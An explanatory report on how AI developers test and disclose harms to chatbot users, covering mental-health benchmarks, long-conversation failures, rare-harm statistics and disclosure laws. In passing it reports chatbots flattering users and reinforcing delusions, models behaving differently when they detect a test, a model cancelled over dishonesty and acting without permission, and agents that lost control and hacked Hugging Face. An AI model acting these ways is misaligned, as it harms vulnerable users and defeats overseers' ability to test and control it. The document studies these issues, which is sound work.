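A search of the technical reports and system cards for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, found that developers had discussed hate speech and discrimination from the start. Nearly all of them dealt with factual accuracy, and in the last two years they had paid more attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers said very little about deskilling or addiction.

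Chalkidis and Søgaard then searched papers from the leading AI conferences. The number of safety papers grew from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025, but only 10 of the roughly 18,000 papers on all subjects in 2025 dealt with harm to users' thinking or mental health. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling across all four years.

Deskilling is an example of a harm that customers don't punish. A student who has a chatbot write his essay every week is happy with the product because he gets better marks and a free evening, and he may not discover that he can't write until he sits an exam. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that companies have no clear economic reason to make him do more of the work himself, and that advising people to use a chatbot less would directly reduce its traffic. By contrast, reducing errors makes users trust a product, and blocking offensive content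 makes them comfortable with it.

Chalkidis and Søgaard give four other possible causes. The law requires companies to deal with some harms, such as discrimination. Some harms are easy to recognize in a single answer, while dependence develops over months. Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress. And academics tend to follow the industry. Chalkidis and Søgaard say this list rests heavily on their own perception, and their counts can't show which cause matters most.

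However, the growing attention to weapons in developers' research is hard to attribute to ordinary users. Regulation and concern about catastrophe explain it better, although business buyers might have asked for some of the work on cyberattacks.

In these counts, a risk mentioned once in a system card is recorded as considered, however little the developer did about it. Sycophancy wasn't among the search terms, so the counts could miss the work on flattery that OpenAI promised after April 2025. Chalkidis and Søgaard checked the matches in developers' documents by hand but had too many conference papers to check those too. They also didn't separate companies' papers from universities'. Conference papers appear months after researchers submit them, so studies prompted by the GPT-4o episode would mostly have come out in 2026.

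### How developers write about safety

Developers also publish blog posts, policies and opinion pieces about safety, which reach more people than research papers. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analyses 75 such documents, collected by July 2025 from the top 25 relevant search results for each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It examines who the companies say is responsible for safety and which risks they emphasize.

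In these documents, developers promise to protect customers but also give them a share of the responsibility. OpenAI assures businesses that it doesn't train on their data by default. Google prohibits certain uses of its AI and warns that people may trust an AI system too much or ignore its safety advice.

The documents describe a much wider group of beneficiaries than customers. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and Anthropic compared its tests to monitoring nuclear power stations and flight-testing aircraft. The documents cover risks ranging from biased answers to biological weapons. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's public language, cites earlier reporting that the company's executives presented safety mainly in terms of catastrophic risk and drew attention away from more immediate problems such as lost jobs.

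De and colleagues found the developers much vaguer about who should be held responsible for harm after it happens. The developers often wrote about shared responsibility for preventing harm, but Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law for AI. A company that says it serves humanity but resists new liability is asking third parties to trust its good intentions.

This language is weak evidence of what developers do, since publishing a blog post takes little effort. De and colleagues also began from a critical view of corporate power, and other readers might interpret the same passages more generously. A bigger limitation for studying customers' influence is that they left out marketing material, and they dropped Microsoft because most of its documents addressed other businesses. A developer would be most likely to use such documents to tell customers that its product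 is safe, so the study may understate customers' importance to developers.

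## How risks in use differ from risks tested before release

Developers have published little research on how chatbots affect the people who use them, and for a long time the tests they ran before releasing a model rarely measured these effects either. A model can pass all these tests and still harm users, because some risks arise or become visible only when people use the product.

More than 100 experts, with support from over 30 countries, prepared the International AI Safety Report 2026. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, they concluded that tests often fail to anticipate how AI performs in the real world. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently. Developers can't fix that by adding more test questions. But many known harms to users have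 simpler causes.

### Malicious users and vulnerable ones

Many safety tests assume a user who wants to do harm. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define a model's harmful capabilities as its capacity to make a user better at causing harm, for example through cybercrime or biological weapons. They recommend testing each model without safeguards to measure how much it could help a criminal, and again with safeguards to see whether it refuses.

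This is a sensible way to protect third parties, but it misses much of the danger to a vulnerable user. Suppose a woman in a manic episode has barely slept for a week. She asks a chatbot to help her write a resignation letter and a plan for spending her savings. Neither request is dangerous in itself, so the model has no reason to refuse, and its help harms her.

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI model behavior, found failures of this kind in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models from eight developers. Newer models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide. Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note to the family. Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) likewise found that every model they tested handled indirect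 or ambiguous signs of risk poorly.

An average score can hide such failures. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations for testing models, includes 332 about mental health, according to *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026). Based on the paper's percentages, about 89 of these concern postpartum depression, 15 a suicidal crisis and 3 psychosis. A model could fail all three psychosis conversations with little effect on its overall score.

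In September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a broader test of how AI models respond to conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most earlier evaluations in this field concentrated on emergencies. More than half of the new test's 1,215 invented conversations involve no acute problem, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. OpenAI designed the test, used one of its own models to grade the answers and published the scores. Since the test is open, outsiders can repeat it with a different grader.

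### Long conversations

Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed 18 people who had experienced delusions after using chatbots or were coping with a loved one who had. The delusions arose during long conversations in which people decided they had made a great discovery or awakened the chatbot, according to El Financiero's *El lado oscuro de los chatbots de IA* (2026). Someone who is becoming psychotic may also talk for longer, so these cases can't show that the length of the conversations caused the delusions. But a test made of single questions would miss anything that develops over a long conversation.

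OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations as one area where the company needed to strengthen its safeguards. Long conversations are difficult partly because each response adds another chance of failure. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. If each response has a 1% chance of violating the policies, independently of the others, a conversation with 100 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one violation (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At the earlier model's 86% rate, the chance reaches 95% after 20 responses.

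In real use, one failure probably makes the next more likely. Once a model has agreed that a user is a prophet, that agreement becomes part of the text it works from in its next answer. Fewer conversations may therefore go wrong than the calculation for independent failures suggests, but those that do may go much further wrong.

Longer tests find more problems. Mpathic, a Seattle company, tested six major models on suicide and eating disorders. For suicide, clinicians working with the company designed 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or built up slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

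Even 15 turns is a short conversation for someone who talks to a chatbot all night. OpenAI says fewer than 2% of teenage users spent more than three consecutive hours on ChatGPT, according to Engadget. If ChatGPT still has about 100 million users under 18, that could be nearly 2 million teenagers.

Risk can also build up across separate conversations. Someone may tell ChatGPT on Monday that they are losing hope, then ask an ordinary-looking question about medicines on Thursday. In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that performance improved by 39% on tests that spread the signs of suicide or self-harm over several conversations. OpenAI didn't give the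 starting rate, so the share of safe responses could have risen from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%.

OpenAI also checked whether the notes made everyday chats worse and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. It hasn't said what it would have done if users had preferred the answers without notes.

### The model and the product around it

Researchers often test a model through its API, which lets software send it questions directly. Most people use the same model in an app, where the developer adds standing instructions, memory of earlier chats and safety features. Stored memories sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse, so a test that starts with an empty memory could underestimate the flattery.

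*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) measures how far GPT-4o and GPT-5 encouraged delusions and conspiracy theories through the API and in the chat interface. The researchers held 56 conversations of 20 turns each and found large differences between the two. If they divided the conversations evenly, each model had only 14 in each setting, so chance could have affected the size of the differences.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study the same question. Transluce found that, apart from banners listing crisis resources, the apps weren't generally safer than the API. Both findings can be right, because an app can behave differently from the API without being safer on average, and because Transluce could test only newer models in the apps, as the developers had already removed the older ones.

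Researchers disagree about whether most studies test the chat interface. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studies almost never do. Cantor, Huang and colleagues, in *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, write that earlier evaluations focused on it. The two teams may have had different kinds of study in mind, but a reader who sees only a model's score could easily be wrong about which setting was tested.

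A test that grades only a model's answers would miss harms that come from the product's interface. A woman planning to leave a violent partner may get excellent advice from a chatbot, but the conversation stays in a sidebar where he can read it. *AI's Next Safety Test*, by the Australian think tank Per Capita, criticizes OpenAI for concentrating on users' inner distress and neglecting dangers from the people around them. It cites the quick-exit buttons common on domestic-violence websites.

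Risks in use differ even more from those tested before release when a model can use tools. A chatbot can help the woman in the manic episode write her resignation letter, but an agent with access to her email can also send it. Transluce and the other researchers tested conversations, so their results don't show how often an agent would send such a letter.

### Safeguards in other companies' products

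A deployer that uses a developer's model doesn't automatically get the safeguards in the developer's app. ChatGPT's parental controls and age estimates apply to ChatGPT accounts, so a teenager using a companion app that runs on an OpenAI model has neither unless the deployer builds its own.

Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested how 25 chatbots, 15 of them companions, responded to teenagers' health crises. General assistants recognized that the teenager needed further help in 90% of conversations and companion chatbots in 40%, according to HealthDay's *Companion Chatbots Have Fewer Safeguards for Teens Than General-Assistant Chatbots* (2025). The assistants referred the teenager to a specific resource 73% of the time and the companions 11%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing safeguards, because some companion apps may have used weaker models, and instructions to play a romantic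 partner may stop a chatbot from breaking character when it should.

Products designed for mental health can fail too. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* rates Wysa, an app with 6 million users, an unacceptable risk for teenagers. Researchers posing as 13-year-olds found that the app would play adult sexual games with them. They tested the finished app, so the result doesn't show whether the underlying model or Wysa's own design caused the failure.

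If Transluce is right that banners are the main protection the big apps add to conversations, a deployer could easily copy that protection. But a banner protects users little if the answer beneath it is harmful. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that models increasingly urge users to seek support and supply the harmful material in the same response.

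### How many users show signs of crisis

A harm can be rare enough for ordinary tests to miss and still affect a great many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental-health crisis. Its staff wrote detailed guides to the signs, asked outside experts to review them, and measured how often the signs appeared in real conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates for users active in a given week:

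- 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.
- 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was about 1.2 million. OpenAI says the three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

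The estimates count people who show signs of trouble, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Any population this large includes people with psychosis, and many of them would have been ill even if they had never used a chatbot. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how many got worse because of what ChatGPT told them.

OpenAI also warned that the figures might change materially, since small errors matter when cases are rare. Suppose 500 people in a group of 1 million show signs of psychosis, and a detector correctly flags 400 of them but also flags 300 people who don't. Those 700 flags would put the rate at 0.07%, although the true rate is 0.05%. Three in seven flags would be wrong, even though the detector wrongly flagged only 0.03% of the people without signs.

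OpenAI published the estimates along with results for an update to GPT-5, which it had measured in three ways. The table shows how much unwanted answers decreased. The figures for the automated tests are based on the pass rates OpenAI reported.

| Subject | Real conversations | OpenAI's automated tests | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
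| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

In every row, the clinicians reported a smaller fall than the first two columns show. This is unexpected because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the first two columns compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5, which OpenAI has said was already better than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. The three measures used different conversations, which could explain the difference. It may also be that the automated tests measured how well the model followed OpenAI's rules, while the clinicians cared about other things as well.

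Clinicians also disagreed with one another about whether an answer was desirable. They reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen by coin toss.

Outsiders have criticized how little the estimates cover. According to KFF Health News, Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist who used to lead the US National Institute of Mental Health, said OpenAI engineers had told him that 5% to 10% of users relied on ChatGPT for mental health support. That would be 40 to 80 million people, and OpenAI's three categories cover only the most worrying cases among them. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) blames much of the gap in public knowledge on companies' deliberate secrecy. It also quotes the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei, who thinks people who use a chatbot for everything else drift into using it for emotional support,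 a change that a count of one week's users can't show.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and its May announcement covered the safety summaries, but neither gave a new estimate of how many users show signs of crisis. At the 2025 rate for psychosis and mania, 1.2 billion weekly users would include 840,000 people with such signs. Better answers from ChatGPT wouldn't necessarily reduce that number, because it also depends on users' mental health before they start chatting.

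### Why an A/B test can miss a rare harm

Suppose a new version of ChatGPT would raise the weekly share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.10%. Among 800 million users, that is 240,000 more people. To detect the change in an A/B test, OpenAI would need about 148,000 users in each group. The usual formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

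Here n is the number of users in each group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally safe, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The formula assumes that the company assigns users at random, counts each person once and detects signs without error. An imperfect detector would require larger groups.

With 148,000 users in each group, the company would expect about 104 people with signs in one group and 148 in the other. With 10,000 in each, it would expect 7 and 10, a difference that chance could easily produce.

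OpenAI has enough users for the larger test, since both groups together would be less than 0.04% of its 800 million. The more basic problem with its A/B tests in April 2025 was that they measured how much users liked and used the product, not how many were becoming unwell, so someone with a growing delusion might even have improved the results.

Smaller companies can't solve the problem this way, because a deployer with 50,000 users couldn't fill even one of the groups. Almost no company has enough users to compare rates of rarer harms. Telling a rate of 1 in a million from 1.5 in a million would take about 78 million users in each group.

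A test of this kind also exposes people to the harm it measures. In the example with 148,000 users, the new version would cause about 44 people in the second group to show signs of psychosis or mania. That is far fewer than 240,000, but still a reason to look for the problem in simulations first.

### How developers observe real use

Developers can also look for harm in conversations people have already had. Anthropic built a system called Clio to do this without having staff read private chats. An AI model summarizes conversations and groups similar ones, and analysts see descriptions of the groups with personal details removed. Clio can reveal a use that nobody thought to test. But it leaves out very small groups to protect privacy, which could hide a rare harm. It also can't show what a user did after closing the app.

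Apart from a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, which independent evaluators must take at face value, the public has little information about how chatbots behave in large-scale use, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* points out.

Tests based on real use are easier to share. OpenAI wrote a set of long conversations based on real-world scenarios and chose ones its models were likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on them. Because the cases are unusually hard, the score is useful for comparing models but doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails a typical user.

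Outsiders can check more of Transluce's evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns instead of the chats themselves, Axios reports. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. It then published the simulated conversations, the grades, a dataset on how people use the chatbots, and a template of its agreements with the developers. Anyone can check how Transluce graded an answer, but only the developers can check whether the patterns they sent were representative.

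The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of Transluce's simulated conversations, depending on the model. The older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. These three came from different developers, so OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o wasn't unique. Customers could use the wide range among new models to choose between them, but they may not hear about it.

Incident reports can follow one person over time, which these methods can't do. Lawsuits can reveal chat logs and internal documents, and doctors can see what happened to a patient afterwards. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that at one large medical center, 61% of the cases doctors linked to chatbots involved people in their first episode of psychosis. If that is typical, a developer couldn't protect most of these users by warning people with a history of psychosis. But incident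 reports can't show how common a harm is, because they leave out everyone who never sues, talks to a reporter or reaches a hospital.

### Whether a bad result can stop a release

When OpenAI published its estimates in October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. An addendum to GPT-5's system card describes two new sets of test conversations. One is used to test whether answers follow OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence, and the other whether they follow its rules for users who may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. The company picked cases that its existing models handled badly and warned that the error rates don't represent normal use.

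After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised that bad behaviour could block a launch. Its October announcement added a test for emotional reliance but did not give a score that would block one. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra showed that poor results can stop a release, though those results concerned honesty and acting without permission.

Developers have been more definite about dangerous abilities. Bowen and colleagues reviewed safety reports in early 2025 and found that Anthropic had disclosed whether its Claude 3 and 3.5 models had crossed specific thresholds. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model compared results with and without safeguards, while Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. The review covered only large-scale harms, so it doesn't show how any of the three tested for flattery, emotional reliance or failures in long conversations. Responding to Transluce's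 findings, Anthropic told Axios that it had invested heavily in training with expert advice and in software that detects signs of crisis. It didn't say whether a poor result would delay a model's release.

It is harder to set a pass mark for emotional dependence than for dangerous instructions. A developer can decide that a model fails if it even once gives working instructions for making a pathogen. Emotional dependence rarely results from one answer, and clinicians often disagree about which answers are bad. A pass mark would therefore be somewhat arbitrary, but without one, a developer under pressure to launch can decide after the test that a bad score was good enough.

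### Harms that developers can learn about only from use

Developers reply that no set of tests could catch every problem. After withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that real-world use helps it spot problems and understand "what matters most to users". Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, agrees that there will always be failures, but told Axios that the solution is to anticipate them.

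The developers' argument is convincing for uses that nobody expected. It would have been hard to write good tests for deeply personal advice before anyone knew how people talked to a chatbot about their lives. But the argument doesn't justify the lack of a test for flattery, since Anthropic already had one, or the late attention to emotional attachment, which OpenAI had seen among Replika's users.

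A company that plans to learn about risks from people's use of its products has to look for harm. In early 2025, OpenAI wasn't yet looking for self-harm or distress among its users, so it wasn't learning what it could from the risks they were taking.

Once OpenAI looked at users' conversations, users influenced its safety tests without asking for anything. Even if a user with delusions never complains, his conversations can show a developer what to test. Such conversations probably weren't the only reason for the new tests, because the Raine family had sued OpenAI two months before it announced them.

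## What users must be told, and whether telling them changes anything

Developers know much more than their customers about how chatbots fail, and lawmakers have begun to make them disclose some of this knowledge. A patient who asks a hospital's chatbot about combining two medicines might want to know that an AI is answering, how often it gets doses wrong, and how its underlying model performed in safety tests. Many laws now give her the right to know she is talking to an AI. Few address dosing errors, and safety test results appear mainly in documents she is unlikely to open.

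### Notices that a chatbot is an AI

The European Union's rule, *Article 50* of its AI Act, covers the widest range of products. Under the current wording, published by the European Commission, a chatbot must let people know by the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

The company that puts a chatbot on the market under its own name must notify users, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. If a software firm builds another company's model into a chatbot and sells the chatbot under its own brand, the software firm has to provide the notice.

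Other parts of Article 50 protect people who may never have chosen an AI product. Businesses must label deepfakes, and they must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A shop that uses AI to read its visitors' emotions must tell them. Companies whose systems generate text, images or sound must mark the output in a way software can detect.

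Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. A law amending the AI Act took effect six days earlier and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but it did not change the chatbot notice requirement, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The only grace period is for the detectable marks, which systems already on the market don't need until December 2.

New York and California regulate a narrower group of products, companion chatbots. New York requires a notice even when the user plainly knows she is talking to a chatbot (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). California's SB 243 requires one only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human (ETO AGORA, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*).

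| Rule | In force since | When the company must give notice | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2, 2026 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| New York's companion law | November 5, 2025 | At the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours while it continues | Up to $15,000 a day |
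| California's SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | If a reasonable person would be misled | Damages of at least $1,000 for a user who sues |

Someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI companion would therefore get regular notices in New York but perhaps none in California or Europe. The hospital's patient probably gets nothing from SB 243 either, because the law excludes chatbots used only for customer service or business operations, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026). It is less clear whether it covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which many people use for both work and company.

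China's rules on human-like AI services require providers to tell every user directly that they are talking to an AI and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, whatever the user's age, Just Security reports. Five government bodies issued the rules on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15, according to Latham & Watkins.

More US states will soon have laws of this kind. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

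### Warnings about limits and risks

Laws require much less disclosure about what a chatbot does badly. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to carry a disclaimer that they may not be suitable for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. China requires warnings about overdependence. A company can satisfy either rule without giving users any figures, such as how often its chatbot mishandles a crisis.

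The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems will require more detail about accuracy and limitations, but the information will go to the organisation using the system. For example, an employer that buys software to screen job applicants will receive it, but the applicants won't.

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information, although none of these laws requires it to. The warning may help some users, and it also gives the company something to cite if a user sues over a wrong answer.

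### Results of safety tests

California's SB 53 is the main US law on what developers must publish about catastrophic risk. It has been in force since January 1, 2026, and applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue face extra duties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026):

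- They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year.
- Before they release a new model, they must publish a report on its abilities, its limits and the results of safety assessments.
- Every three months, or on another schedule they agree with the state, they must send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models.

All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but customers can't sue over one.

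Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own plan instead of following a prescribed set of tests. The state can penalize a developer that doesn't follow its plan.

The government is the main audience for disclosures under SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law is meant to give policymakers better evidence for later laws. SB 53 leaves developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies some power to check. Lay users may read what developers publish, but the law doesn't rely on them to act on it.

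The EU similarly requires companies that make general-purpose models to give documentation to regulators and to businesses that build on those models. The hospital's software supplier would receive some of it, and the patient would have to trust the supplier to read it.

### Penalties and enforcement

For a large developer, some of the penalties are tiny. OpenAI's revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is roughly $1,260 a second, so New York's maximum daily fine equals about 12 seconds of revenue, and SB 53's $1 million equals about 13 minutes. The European maximum of 3% of annual turnover is much larger and would be $1.2 billion on turnover of $40 billion.

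New York's law is a greater threat to a small companion app, because a full year of maximum fines comes to nearly $5.5 million, which could close a start-up. SB 243 could also become expensive if many users sued together, since 10,000 successful claims would cost at least $10 million. New York users can't sue under their state's law, and any fines go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

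By late November 2026, no regulator appears to have announced a fine under the New York law, SB 243, SB 53 or Europe's chatbot rule in Article 50. This may be because companies are complying or because nobody is checking. The Article 50 rule had also been in force for less than four months.

The closest thing to enforcement of SB 53 has come from the Midas Project, a private watchdog. In February, it accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In September, the group made a new accusation about the Astra models, saying OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

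SB 53 also failed its first big test, since it did not cover the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by claiming to test its models in secure, closely monitored environments. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation and a court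 order for better monitoring and safer testing.

California's complaint says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all of them. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has faced the same challenge and that it has engaged constructively with the state. If the state's account is right, it still hadn't learned what happened in most of those cases, even with a year-old transparency law and a subpoena, and customers know even less.

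### How a notice is supposed to improve a product

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe how information can change a company's behaviour. People notice the information, understand it, and choose differently because of it. The company sees this and improves its product to win them back. If any of these steps fails, the company has no commercial reason to respond.

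Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of successful disclosure, but they may have raised restaurants' scores without making diners much healthier. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a grade in the window, where people see it as they decide where to eat. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hygiene scores rose and that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) attributed the fall in illness to the end of a salmonella outbreak.

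In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that requiring companies to disclose information usually fails. People don't want to study every decision they make, and many can't understand what they receive. A warning that might work alone also gets lost among dozens of others. They add that lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the government almost nothing and few people oppose it, so they may use it in place of rules that would work better.

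*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the software licence, and most of those read little of it. Careful readers therefore look too few to force sellers to offer everyone fair terms, as economists had hoped they would.

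Food labels are a better case for disclosure. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies and found that labelling was associated with a 64% reduction in manufacturers' use of artificial trans fat. That figure comes from only a few of the studies, and bad publicity about trans fat could explain part of the reduction. Still, a manufacturer may improve a product because it expects a bad number on the label to reduce sales, even if few shoppers would have read it.

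### The line under the chat box

The warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes gives users no reason to switch to Anthropic's or Google's chatbots, which carry similar warnings. It is short and appears where people use the product, so it resembles a restaurant grade more than a software licence. But a restaurant grade helps diners choose because the restaurant next door may have a different one.

The same warning that the chatbot may be wrong appears under every answer, whether the user asked for the capital of France or the dose of a heart medicine. The chatbot is far more likely to be wrong about the dose. People who have seen the warning below a hundred correct answers may reasonably stop looking at it.

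Suppose 1,000 people each receive a wrong answer to a medical question from a chatbot that displays a one-line warning. Four hundred notice the warning, 200 of them think it might apply to their question, and 50 check with a pharmacist. The warning has protected those 50, which is a substantial benefit from one line of text. But if only two of them like the chatbot less and stop using it, the developer loses 0.2% of the group. It can't see what the other 48 did after closing the app, so they look like satisfied users in its usage data.

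A warning can protect users without influencing the developer. To influence the developer, it would have to make one product look worse than another. A notice that a chatbot gave unsafe advice in 8% of independent medical tests, compared with 3% for a rival, might do this. Developers would then have a reason to improve their scores, but also to train their models for that particular test.

### Who reads a system card

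System cards contain plenty of information that could distinguish one model from another, but hardly any customers see them. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 is about 120 pages long. A software licence at least appears during the purchase, whereas customers have to look for a system card on a separate web page.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is convincing when applied to lay readers of such a document. A shorter version might not help them much, because they can't judge whether a good result reflects a safe model or an easy test. If the developer leaves out the details, even an expert may not be able to tell.

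Their argument is weaker for specialists, who read these documents as part of their jobs. Researchers compare system cards, journalists report the alarming parts, and the Midas Project checks OpenAI's publications against its promises. A bank's purchasing department could read a system card on behalf of thousands of employees. Fung, Graham and Weil recognized that such intermediaries can explain complicated information to everyone else.

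But a developer that responds to the Midas Project or the attorney general isn't responding to its customers. Published safety claims can also affect developers through the courts, even if no customer read them. If the California suit succeeds, OpenAI will have a stronger reason to make its testing match its public descriptions. It will also have a reason to describe its testing more vaguely, though a law requiring detailed reports could prevent that.

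### Whether people trust AI less when it has a label

Labels can have a large effect on people who would otherwise think they were dealing with a human. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that didn't reveal it was a machine sold as much as experienced salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it revealed this at the start of the call, sales fell by almost 80%.

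This experiment is some of the best evidence for a legal duty to identify chatbots. Customers cared very much whether the caller was a chatbot, and the company had a strong commercial reason not to tell them. The experiment doesn't show that telling customers helped them choose well, because the chatbot was as competent as the best salespeople and some customers may have hung up on a good offer.

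People also lose trust in a person who admits to using AI. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in all. Students trusted a professor about 16% less if he disclosed using AI for grading, and clients trusted a graphic designer about 20% less. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI. Schilke and Reimann think people see work done with AI as less legitimate.

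These results apply to the hospital more than to OpenAI. Everyone who opens ChatGPT knows it is an AI, but a hospital may worry that patients will trust its advice service less if they learn it uses AI. Staying quiet would avoid some awkwardness at the risk of losing more trust if patients found out from a newspaper. The law requires the hospital to tell patients if a chatbot talks to them directly, but generally not if a doctor drafts a reply with AI and sends it herself.

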